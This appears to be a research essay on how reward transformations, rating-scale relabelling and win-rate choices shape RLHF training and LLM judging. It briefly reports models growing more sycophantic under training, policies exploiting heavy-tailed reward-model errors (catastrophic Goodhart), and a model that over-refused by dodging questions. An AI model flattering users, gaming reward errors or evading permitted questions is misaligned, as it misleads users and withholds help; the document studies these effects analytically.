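The gaps between scores can determine whether training makes a behaviour more or less common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that when optimization is weak (large β), the change in how often a model flatters users is roughly proportional to the covariance between flattery and the reward. Suppose only the middle response in the example is flattering. With scores 0, 1 and 4, it scores below the average, so training makes flattery rarer. Changing the scores to 0, 1.9 and 2 keeps the ranking the same but puts the flattering response above the average, so training makes flattery more common.

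### Choosing a transformation for a purpose

If the spacing of the scores affects the trained model, developers can try to choose it well. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, which proposed the log σ transformation in 2024, derives it from a goal. Suppose we want to sample from the reference model's responses, but only from the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the target is proportional to π_ref(y) · P(good | y). Penalized training with β = 1 reaches this target if the reward is log P(good | y). If a response counts as good when a grader would prefer it to a fixed reference response, the Bradley-Terry model gives

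log P(good | y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* illustrates the effect with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. The smaller change seems closer to what most people would want, and it depends less on how accurately the reward model distinguishes between two excellent responses.

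With several reward models, the sum of the transformed scores can be treated as the log of the chance that a response is good on every property only if the judgments are independent for a given response. Sometimes this assumption hardly matters. If one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, its chance of being good on both is between 80% and 90%, however the judgments are related. A response with chances of 45% and 99% has a 44% to 45% chance of being good on both, so the first is clearly better. But if the first response's chances were 70% and 70%, its chance of being good on both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and the ranking would depend on the assumption.

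The researchers tested the method by training a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless with a range of penalty strengths. The reference score was that of a stock refusal for harmlessness and the 85th percentile of sampled responses' scores for helpfulness. The choice of reference matters because the transformation is nearly linear well below it and nearly flat well above it. In evaluations by a separate judge model, the transformed rewards gave larger improvements at every level of KL divergence.

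*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) discards the original spacing between scores by replacing each score with its quantile u, the probability that the response beats a random response from the reference model to the same prompt, with ties counting as half. Monotone transformations of the scores leave these quantiles unchanged, even if each prompt has a different transformation. In the example, the quantiles are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 for all three rows of the table, and training on them with β = 1/3 gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 in each row.

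Using u as the reward gives the best trade-off between the KL penalty and the win rate against the reference model, as judged by the reward model. Using log u imitates best-of-N selection. If there are no ties, best-of-N returns response y with probability N · π_ref(y) · uᴺ⁻¹. This is also the KL-penalized optimum for the reward log u with β = 1/(N − 1).

But the spacing between quantiles now depends on how common each response is under the reference model. Suppose the worst 1% of its responses are dangerous and the next 1% are dull. Their average quantiles are 0.005 and 0.015, so the gap between them is 0.01 no matter how much worse the dangerous responses are.

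Balashankar and colleagues then apply a second transformation to u, chosen for how people will use the model. If a system will keep the best of several responses, a good choice is e^(10u), which emphasizes improvements at the top. If an attacker will try several times and needs only one harmful response, the worst response matters most, so they use −e^(−10u). With this transformation, raising a response from the 10th to the 20th percentile adds about 1,100 times as much reward as raising it from the 80th to the 90th.

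They tested this on PaLM 2 models, estimating each quantile from 100 reference responses per prompt. When each model kept the best of four responses, the win rate was up to 3% higher for helpfulness and 8% higher for summarization than with the best existing methods. For harmlessness, where each model's worst responses were compared, the win rate was up to 5% higher. A larger model judged the responses, and it agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. The quantile estimates are also noisy. With 100 samples, the standard error at the median is 0.05, which is enough to change e^(10u) by a factor of about 1.6.

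In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea from economics that an extra unit of a good is worth less to people who already have plenty. Their best version leaves helpfulness scores unchanged and transforms each harmlessness score r into log(r + 1) if r is positive and 2r otherwise. A harmlessness score of 3 becomes 1.39, while −3 becomes −6.

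They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on the sum of the two transformed rewards. A larger model then compared its responses with those of a model trained on untransformed rewards. Excluding ties, the larger model judged the first model's responses more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. Changing the slope for negative scores from 2 to 1 raised the harmlessness figure to 88% but lowered the helpfulness figure to 7%, because the model kept dodging questions.

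Other results in the paper make it hard to attribute the improvement to the transformation. Some settings in the paper's parameter search only add a constant to every helpfulness score, which can't change the best policy. Adding 3 gave test-set win rates of 75% for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness, the same as the main result. Adding 5 gave 47% and 57%. Either results vary greatly between training runs, or the training algorithm is sensitive to a constant that shouldn't matter. The experiment would need repeated runs of each setting to separate these effects from the effect of the transformation's curve.

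### Equal accuracy, unequal training

A monotone transformation can also slow training by reducing the variance of the reward across the responses a language model is likely to give. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect. Suppose a model usually gives one of three responses and very rarely gives a terrible fourth. One reward model scores the usual responses 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.98, 0.99 and 1. Both score the terrible one −1. The two reward models have the same ranking, accuracy and range, but the first has 2,500 times as much variance across the usual responses.

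Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes training slow, because the objective is almost flat around the starting model. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the one used in training.

In their main experiment, a high-quality reward model served as the true reward. They made a perfectly accurate but low-variance copy of it by shrinking the differences between responses' rewards without changing the responses' order. They also trained five ordinary reward models, put all the rewards on a common scale, and used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model.

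| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five ordinary reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| Low-variance copy | 0.11 | 100% |

The low-variance copy raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one ordinary reward model worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to have high accuracy and low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, models trained on an ordinary reward model stopped improving sooner, and their true reward sometimes fell.

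Multiplying every score by 10 makes the variance 100 times as large, but it also amplifies the noise in the estimated direction of improvement, and it did not change the pattern of results in preliminary tests. Variance also depends on the language model. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. For best-of-N selection, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal whatever its variance.

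### Dividing by the spread within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, rescales rewards automatically. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each response.

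| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
| --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 100, 110, 120 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 4 | −0.98, −0.39, 1.37 |

Advantages are z-scores of the rewards within a group, so positive affine transformations don't change them, and the first two groups have the same advantages. Squaring the rewards changes their relative spacing, so the middle response's advantage goes from zero to negative. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested the invariance on fixed groups of responses and found that four positive affine transformations did not systematically change the training coefficients. Developers often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) proves that the invariance is exact only without this constant. With it, rescaling the rewards multiplies all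 the advantages in a group by the same factor.

GRPO ignores every monotone transformation of the reward in two cases. If a reward has only two values, one for right answers and one for wrong, any increasing relabelling of them is a positive affine transformation. And in a group of two, the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes training with such groups in terms of pairwise preferences. This description does not hold for larger groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that, for a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, dividing by the standard deviation moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19. The probabilities learned by a model with 9 billion parameters were within 0.01 of the predicted values.

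Removing the scale separately for each prompt may also remove real information. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 produce the same advantages as 0, 5 and 10, so a prompt on which the responses hardly differ has as much influence as one on which they differ greatly. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is about 0.5 if the model succeeds half the time and about 0.1 if it succeeds 1% of the time. In large groups, dividing by it therefore raises the harder prompt's weight fivefold relative to the other prompt's. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with these rewards, GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, averaged over prompts, instead of the probability itself. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies as the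 step that changes the objective.

If the reward is a sum of several rewards, GRPO removes only the scale of the total, so changing the unit of one reward can still change which response scores higher. *MO-GRPO* (2025) avoids this by converting each reward to a z-score within the group before adding them. In a group of two where one response is more helpful and the other is safer, the two responses then tie, however large the difference in either reward.

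### When a safety guarantee depends on the numbering

The KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the trained model close to the reference model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Extreme rewards are then common enough that a policy can gain a lot of reward by occasionally producing outputs that receive them, while barely increasing its KL divergence from the reference model.

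Suppose that under the reference model, the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. A reward above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this probability to 1% increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also increases the average by about 15, with a divergence of 0.0003. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the model gains a high score but almost no true utility. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

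Taking the logarithm of every reward preserves the ranking but makes this distribution light-tailed. The first policy then gains 0.07 instead of 15. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a light-tailed reward, a small enough divergence always means a small gain. So whether the KL penalty can limit the reward gained this way depends on whether the developer uses the original rewards or their logarithms, even though both are equally accurate.

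Renumbering doesn't fix every problem with heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that accepts only responses whose reward exceeds a very high threshold. If the errors are independent of true utility and their tail is sufficiently heavier than utility's, the accepted responses are no better on average than ordinary ones. Taking logarithms of the rewards and the threshold would not help, because the system would accept the same responses.

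Removing a heavy tail is not always right either. Profits from trading shares really are heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with a bounded reward would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, which is light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best text from this search in 1% of its outputs would gain only about 0.02 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13. This suggests that those reward models were not vulnerable in this way, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light tails also guarantee improvement in true utility only under further assumptions, including that errors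 are independent of true utility, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) changes the penalty instead of the reward. It replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes making very rare responses common more heavily. The paper proves that limiting this divergence also limits how far the reward can rise, provided the reward's tail is sub-Weibull, meaning that it shrinks at least as fast as exp(−xᵃ), up to constants, for some a > 0. This covers some heavy-tailed rewards but not the 1/x³ example. The theorem limits only the measured reward, so it doesn't guarantee that true utility improves.

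## When does relabelling a rating scale reverse an average?

Averages depend on the spacing of the labels, but some comparisons of averages come out the same under every monotone relabelling. We can identify these comparisons from the counts of each rating.

Suppose a judge rates 100 responses from each of two models, X and Y.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
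| X | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 3.60 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 3.75 |

Think of each rating as a climb from the lowest label. A response rated 4 has climbed three steps: from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. The mean is the lowest label plus the size of each step times the share of responses that climb it:

mean = l₁ + (l₂ − l₁) · P(rating > 1) + … + (l₅ − l₄) · P(rating > 4),

where l₁ to l₅ are the labels.

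| Step | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, share that climbs it | 100% | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Y, share that climbs it | 95% | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Y's lead, in percentage points | −5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Y's lead in the mean is the sum of these four leads, each multiplied by the size of its step. A relabelling can give each step any positive size. X leads on the first step, so making that step large enough gives X the higher mean. If the other steps have size 1, this happens once the first is larger than 4. If Y were not behind on any step, it would keep the higher mean under every relabelling.

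The same reasoning shows in general that one group has the higher mean under every increasing relabelling exactly when its share of ratings above each cutoff is at least as large as the other group's, and larger for at least one cutoff. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. If each group has the larger share above some cutoff, a relabelling can reverse the means, as it did for A and B in the opening example.

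A crossing also reveals a tradeoff. Y gets more 5s than X but also more 1s, so the choice between them depends on how bad a 1 is.

### Ratings as ranges on a hidden scale

Many analysts treat each rating as a range on a continuous hidden scale. Someone who answers "very happy" has a level of happiness above some cutoff, and the analyst estimates the distribution of levels from the share of people who give each answer. People who give the same rating can then differ in happiness, which makes reversals easier.

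Suppose the hidden levels in one group are normally distributed with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1, and those in another with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. If we replace every level u by e^u and move the cutoffs in the same way, everyone keeps their place in the order and gives the same answer, so we can't tell from the survey which version is right. When u is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of e^u is e^(μ + σ²/2), so the first group's mean becomes e^0.7, or about 2.0, and the second's becomes e^1.125, or about 3.1. The second group now has the higher mean because a larger share of its people are at very high levels, and exponentiating stretches the top of the scale.

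If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the order instead. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, prove that if two distributions have the same shape, extend without limit in both directions and differ at all in spread, some increasing transformation reverses the order of their means. Two estimated spreads are almost never exactly equal, so under these assumptions almost any comparison of means can be reversed.

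Even when one group's ratings dominate another's, its estimated mean on the hidden scale can be lower. In one of Bond and Lang's examples, 55% of each group are "not too happy". In group A, 25% are "pretty happy" and 20% "very happy", while in group B, 30% are "pretty happy" and 15% "very happy". Group A has the higher mean under any labels that keep the answers in order. But if we fit a separate normal distribution to each group, with the same cutoffs at 0 and 1, A's mean is −0.18 and B's is −0.14. A's curve has to be wider to fit its extra "very happy" people, and because the curve is symmetric, the extra width also places A's "not too happy" people further down, although the survey contains no evidence that they are less happy than B's.

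### The dispute over happiness research

One defence of averaging such data goes back to a 1953 story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. First-year football players complain that their shirt numbers are too low, and a statistician settles the matter by averaging the numbers, even though they serve only as names. Lord's point was that the arithmetic works whatever the numbers stand for. In Mayo-Wilson's terms, this defends statistical hypotheses, such as whether someone handed out the numbers fairly, but not research hypotheses about happiness.

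Happiness researchers also argue, on more practical grounds, that the choice of method rarely matters. In 2004 Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Frijters analysed German life satisfaction with linear regression, which treats the labels as evenly spaced, and with ordered models, which use only their order. They concluded that the choice "makes little difference". Schroeder and Yitzhaki (2015), in *Revisiting the evidence for a cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, object that this agreement is not independent evidence. An ordered logit model, the logistic version of the hidden-scale approach, usually assumes that groups differ only by a shift along the scale, so it rules out crossings regardless of the data. Schroeder and Yitzhaki compared German and non-German residents in eight separate years. The model gave a significant difference in five of them, and in three of those five the actual distributions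 crossed.

They also reversed the association between income and satisfaction in a linear regression on data from the same household survey. Shrinking the steps between low levels of satisfaction relative to those between high levels changed the association from positive to negative. The relabelling did not reverse the effect of income when they compared each person's answers only with their own from other years.

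For men and women, they checked only whether a reversal was possible. It was possible in 41 of 42 comparisons, covering seven areas of life over six years, because the distributions of satisfaction crossed. That count overstates the problem, since the distributions of two groups with nearly identical answers will usually cross somewhere, leaving little difference to reverse. Crossing was less common in mathematics scores from PISA, an international school test, where it occurred in 273 of the 561 pairs among 34 countries.

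The later version of *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, by Bond and Lang (2019), reports that transformations they consider plausible can reverse standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research. The main disagreement came to be about which transformations are plausible.

*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) extends the theorem to regressions of happiness on income, age or other variables. Its test runs a separate regression for each cutoff on the scale, with the share of people at or below the cutoff as the outcome. Relabelling can reverse a variable's effect on the mean only if that variable raises ratings in one part of the scale and lowers them in another, so that its effect has different signs at different cutoffs.

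They apply this to the Easterlin paradox, the claim that long-term economic growth does not make people happier on average. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, each one-unit rise in log income per person went with a fall of 5.4 percentage points in the share of people who were "very happy" and 2.5 points in the share who were "not too happy". With the answers labelled 1, 2 and 3, mean happiness fell slightly as income rose. If the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is instead 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", mean happiness does not change with income, and if it is larger still, mean happiness rises.

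But this rise is never statistically significant, even in the extreme case where "pretty happy" and "very happy" get the same label. Bond and Lang did find a significant reversal, because their hidden scale lets happiness vary with income among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative when relabelling alone can't produce them.

Later evidence mostly supports them on this. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur asked people for a satisfaction rating and then for their exact position within it. Regressions on the exact positions gave nearly the same results as regressions on the ratings, so differences within a rating had little effect. However, this check assumes that people space the scale evenly, and its 11-point scale leaves less room for differences within each rating than a three-point scale does.

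### How uneven do people make a scale?

Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, gives a reason to expect roughly even spacing. People who answer a survey want strangers to understand them but can't agree on a scale beforehand. They therefore look for the interpretation others are most likely to choose, much as two people who have to meet in New York without arranging a place might both go to Grand Central Station. Since familiar scales such as height and weight have equal units, even spacing is the natural choice. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that such ratings may be close to cardinal without being exactly so, and that the useful question is how close they are.

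Kaiser and Lepinteur measure this closeness with a number C:

C = √(variance of the step sizes / largest variance possible for a scale of the same length).

C is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. On a 1-to-5 form, one step of 1.3 and three of 0.9 give C = 0.1.

They then estimated C for 1,268 people in the UK. In one experiment, they told half the participants to treat the satisfaction scale as evenly spaced, then worked out how the other half's labels would have to move to produce the same distribution. This gave C = 0.105. Two other tests, which compared people's ratings of their own height and weight with the actual figures, gave 0.111 and 0.151. Participants also used sliders to show how they had spaced the scale, which gave an average of 0.105. The methods gave different results for which steps were larger, but in all of them the unevenness was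 mild. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore call a relabelling plausible if C is below 0.15, and implausible if it is 0.30 or more.

With this limit they re-examined 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. For about 60% of the estimates, some relabelling could reverse the sign, but a plausible relabelling could do so for only 18%. Of the estimates that the papers' conclusions rested on and that were significant at the 5% level, almost none could be reversed plausibly. Significance was less robust than sign, and results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lost it under a plausible relabelling.

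Comparisons of effect size were much less robust. Plausible relabellings could change the ratio of unemployment's effect to income's effect tenfold. If judge ratings behave the same way, the claim that a new model is better may often survive relabelling even when the claim that it improved twice as much as the old one does not.

For two models, a short calculation gives the smallest C that removes a lead in the mean. Let L be the average of the leads at the steps, S their standard deviation, and K the number of ratings. Then

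smallest C = L / (S · √(K − 2)),

provided that no step has to become negative. For X and Y, L is 3.75 and S is 6.5, so C is 0.33. The labels 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 from the opening example have exactly this value and give both models a mean of 8.4. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's standard, reversing Y's lead is implausible. For the original A and B, the smallest C is only 0.11, so their order is much less secure.

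That standard describes how people rate their satisfaction, height and weight, and it may be wrong for a safety evaluation. If a 1 means a potentially deadly response and a 2 means a rude one, the gap between them should be far larger than the other gaps. A value of C above 0.33 would then be reasonable, and X could rightly come out ahead. C is also hard to compare between short and long scales. When a judge rates from 0 to 100, strongly uneven spacing can have a small C, so the same limit would be too lenient.

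### Mean scores from AI judges

Language-model judges often use only a small part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 judge models to rate the preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred responses often averaged above 8, and two of the strongest judges gave even rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. The difference between two good models' average ratings may then depend mainly on the gaps between ratings around 7, 8 and 9, and on the few responses with very low ratings.

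This crowding also produces ties, and how an evaluator counts them can change which judge looks better. The following results compare two of the judges with GPT-4's preferences on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Judge | Preferred response rated higher | Preferred response rated higher or tied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.9% | 88.0% |
| Phi-4 | 29.4% | 91.6% |

Qwen3 wins if ties count as failures, and Phi-4 wins if they count as successes.

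Girrbach and colleagues break ties by using the judge's probabilities for every possible rating. If a judge gives one response a 4 with certainty, its score is 4. If it gives another a 30% chance of a 2 and a 70% chance of a 5, the score is 4.1. Across a range of benchmarks, these scores agreed with known preferences at least as well as ordinary ratings did. But each score is an average of labels, so relabelling can reverse the order of two individual responses. With the labels 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the first response scores 9 and the second 8.5. Even a median or a count of prompts won can then depend on the spacing of the labels.

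Another approach is to estimate the spacing. The many-facet Rasch model, which Katoch and colleagues recommend for judge scores, assumes that

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ,

where θ is the ability of the model under evaluation, δ the difficulty of the prompt, α the severity of the judge and τₖ the threshold for step k. Suppose θ − δ − α is 1. If the choice is between two neighbouring scores, the higher one has a 73% chance when the threshold is 0 and a 12% chance when it is 3. The thresholds can be unevenly spaced, and because the model uses only the order of the scores, relabelling them doesn't affect it.

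The Rasch model doesn't solve the problem with the mean, because each step up the scale multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^θ. The data therefore affect the estimate of θ only through the total number of steps climbed. If all models answer the same prompts for the same judges, their estimated abilities have the same order as their mean ratings on evenly spaced labels, so Y would again beat X. A higher θ also raises the share of scores above every cutoff, so the Rasch model rules out crossings and can't describe a model that gets both more 1s and more 5s than another. Its advantage is that it corrects for prompt difficulty and judge severity when models face different prompts or judges.

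Katoch and colleagues fitted a combined model of ratings and pairwise choices to MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations. The model corrected for judges' biases, such as favouring longer responses or models from their own developer. The corrected ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with the uncorrected one, so about one pair of models in ten changed order. The measured reversal between Qwen3 and Phi-4 came from counting ties differently. Neither result shows how often relabelling alone would change a leaderboard. The theorem shows only that relabelling could reverse the order of two models wherever their ratings cross, which anyone with the counts of each rating can check.

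### Choosing between judges

Evaluators choose a judge by measuring how well it agrees with people, and different measures of agreement can favour different judges. Suppose 10% of people call a comment toxic. Judge J gives a 1% probability that it is toxic, and judge K gives 25%.

| Measure | J | K | Better judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate (matches the majority) | yes | yes | tie |
| Squared error | 0.008 | 0.023 | J |
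| KL divergence of people's answers from the judge's | 0.144 | 0.072 | K |
| KL divergence of the judge's answers from people's | 0.071 | 0.092 | J |

The first KL divergence heavily penalizes a judge for giving little probability to an answer people do give, and the second penalizes it for giving too much probability to an answer people rarely give.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that two measures can rank some pair of judges in opposite orders unless one measure is a monotone transformation of the other on each item. Meeting this condition still doesn't guarantee the same ranking, because evaluators average over items. If judge J's errors on two items are 0.3 and 0.3, and judge K's are 0 and 0.5, K has the lower mean error (0.25 against 0.30) but J has the lower mean squared error (0.09 against 0.125). Squaring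 relabels the errors without changing their order, but it can reverse the averages because the two distributions of errors cross.

They also measured such disagreements with five judges on real toxicity ratings. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked best by hit rate, Mistral Small ranked best by mean squared error, and one or the other ranked best by KL divergence, depending on its direction. Sonnet would have agreed with people on whether to filter a comment for 61% of comments, and Mistral Small for 6%.

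These figures depend on what the human raters meant. The raters had to choose a single answer, and the data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". If 40% of the people in that group would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer, Sonnet's figure falls to 42% and Mistral Small's rises to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy and recommend asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine language models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by the standard single-answer methods performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with ratings that allowed several answers.

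## Are pairwise choices enough to pick the better model?

An evaluator can avoid rating labels by asking graders only which of two responses they prefer. Evaluators usually summarize the results as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders prefer a model's response to that of a chosen opponent. Relabeling is no longer a concern, but the evaluator must still decide how much each win counts toward the total.

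### The case for win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask which evaluations make sense if pairwise preferences are the only information available. An evaluation returns a single number from four inputs: a distribution of prompts, a model, an opponent, and the probability p that a grader prefers a given response from the model to a given response from the opponent. Zhang and Ranganath impose two conditions on the evaluation.

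Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, with one prompt to which the model and the opponent each always give one fixed response. The score must then be h(p) for some strictly increasing function h. Without this condition, a model that gives only responses people dislike could get a high score.

Prevalence-consistency requires the score of a mixture to be the weighted average of its components' scores. If a model behaves like model 1 30% of the time and like model 2 the rest of the time, its score must be 0.3 times the score of model 1 plus 0.7 times the score of model 2. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents. Accuracy on a fixed set of stored responses violates this condition. Training could make a language model better at ranking the stored pairs but also more likely to write a bad response that isn't among them, and its accuracy would still go up.

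Zhang and Ranganath prove that an evaluation meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

score = E[h(p(x, y, y₀))],

where the average is over prompts x, the model's responses y and the opponent's responses y₀. They call this the h-win rate. The proof works by splitting everything into single cases. A distribution over prompts is a mixture of individual prompts, and a model's behaviour on a prompt is a mixture of individual responses. Prevalence-consistency therefore turns the score into a weighted sum over cases with one prompt and two fixed responses, where each weight is how often the case occurs. By preference-consistency, the score in each case is h(p).

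If h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. The theorem rules out two natural alternatives: the median of p across prompts, which doesn't treat mixtures in proportion, and the share of prompts on which most graders prefer the model, which isn't strictly increasing in p because it gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%. The theorem also allows the average score from a reward model if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because the log-odds of p, log(p/(1 − p)), then equal r(x, y) − r(x, y₀), and their average is the model's mean score minus the opponent's.

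### The choice of h

The theorem doesn't determine h, and different choices of h can change which model is judged better. Suppose models A and B each answer two prompts, and graders compare their responses with the same opponent's.

| | p on prompt 1 | p on prompt 2 | Mean of p | Mean of log p | Mean of log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.575 | −0.83 | 0.78 |

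A has the higher win rate and the higher mean of log p, but B has the higher mean log-odds. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 adds as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.84.

Preference probabilities therefore have the same problem as ratings. The stochastic dominance test for relabelled rating scales also applies, with h as the relabelling. All of A's probabilities are above 0.5, compared with half of B's, but half of B's are above 0.9 and none of A's are. Each model has the larger share above one of these cutoffs, so the choice of h can decide the winner.

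Choosing h(p) = p is practical because graders usually judge each pair once, and the average of their choices, recorded as 1 or 0, estimates the ordinary win rate. Applying another function to each 1 or 0 before averaging gives h(0) + p · (h(1) − h(0)), which is only the win rate on a different scale. To use a different h properly, the evaluator has to estimate p for each pair, either from repeated judgments or from a fitted model. But h(p) = p treats a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 as worth the same as a rise from 0.89 to 0.99, and ease of measurement doesn't justify that assumption.

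### The best model and the better model

Zhang and Ranganath prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds with finite rewards, the same policies are best under every h, whatever the opponent. On each prompt, the response with the highest reward has the highest p against any response the opponent might give, and so also the highest h(p). A policy that always gives a highest-reward response is therefore best under every h.

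This result assumes that training can produce such a policy. In the example, a model that gave B's response to prompt 1 and A's response to prompt 2 would beat both A and B under every h. If A and B are the only models available, the choice between them still depends on h. Similarly, reward functions can share their optimal policies but rank imperfect ones differently.

Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, even the best policy can depend on h. Suppose there is only one prompt, and the opponent gives two responses equally often. Graders prefer response y to each of them with probability 0.6, and prefer response z to the first with probability 0.95 and to the second with probability 0.2. The averages are the same as in the table, so always giving y is better by win rate and always giving z is better by log-odds. No Bradley-Terry scores fit these four probabilities, because y would have to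 score both lower and higher than z.

Zhang and Ranganath also trained Pythia-2.8B to maximize the average of p, log p or the log-odds, with several penalty strengths and two datasets. No choice of h was consistently best. A model's success at its own training objective predicted its final win rate better than the choice of h did. This suggests that optimization problems matter more in training than the choice of h. Because they judged all the trained models by ordinary win rate, the results don't show which h to use for evaluation.

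### The choice of opponent

The choice of opponent can change which model has the higher win rate, even if graders follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If we replace the opponent in the example with one that scores 2 points higher on both prompts, the probability that graders prefer A falls from 0.6 to 0.17 on each prompt. For B it falls from 0.95 to 0.72 on prompt 1 and from 0.2 to 0.03 on prompt 2. B now has the higher win rate, 0.38 against 0.17. Both models' mean log-odds fall by 2, so B's lead on that measure doesn't change. Averaging log-odds removes the effect of the opponent, but only if the Bradley-Terry model is right.

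AI judges' preferences aren't always transitive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every model with one fixed opponent. They used each of 20 models as the opponent in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. In the four groups of three models they examined closely, the judge's preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of the instructions, meaning it preferred a first response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, did this on more than 20%. The cycles arose partly because the judges favoured responses in a particular position.

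No cycles remained when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, but the win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The researchers recommend comparing all pairs of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. After correcting for response length, this raised the Kendall correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes from 0.82 to 0.86.

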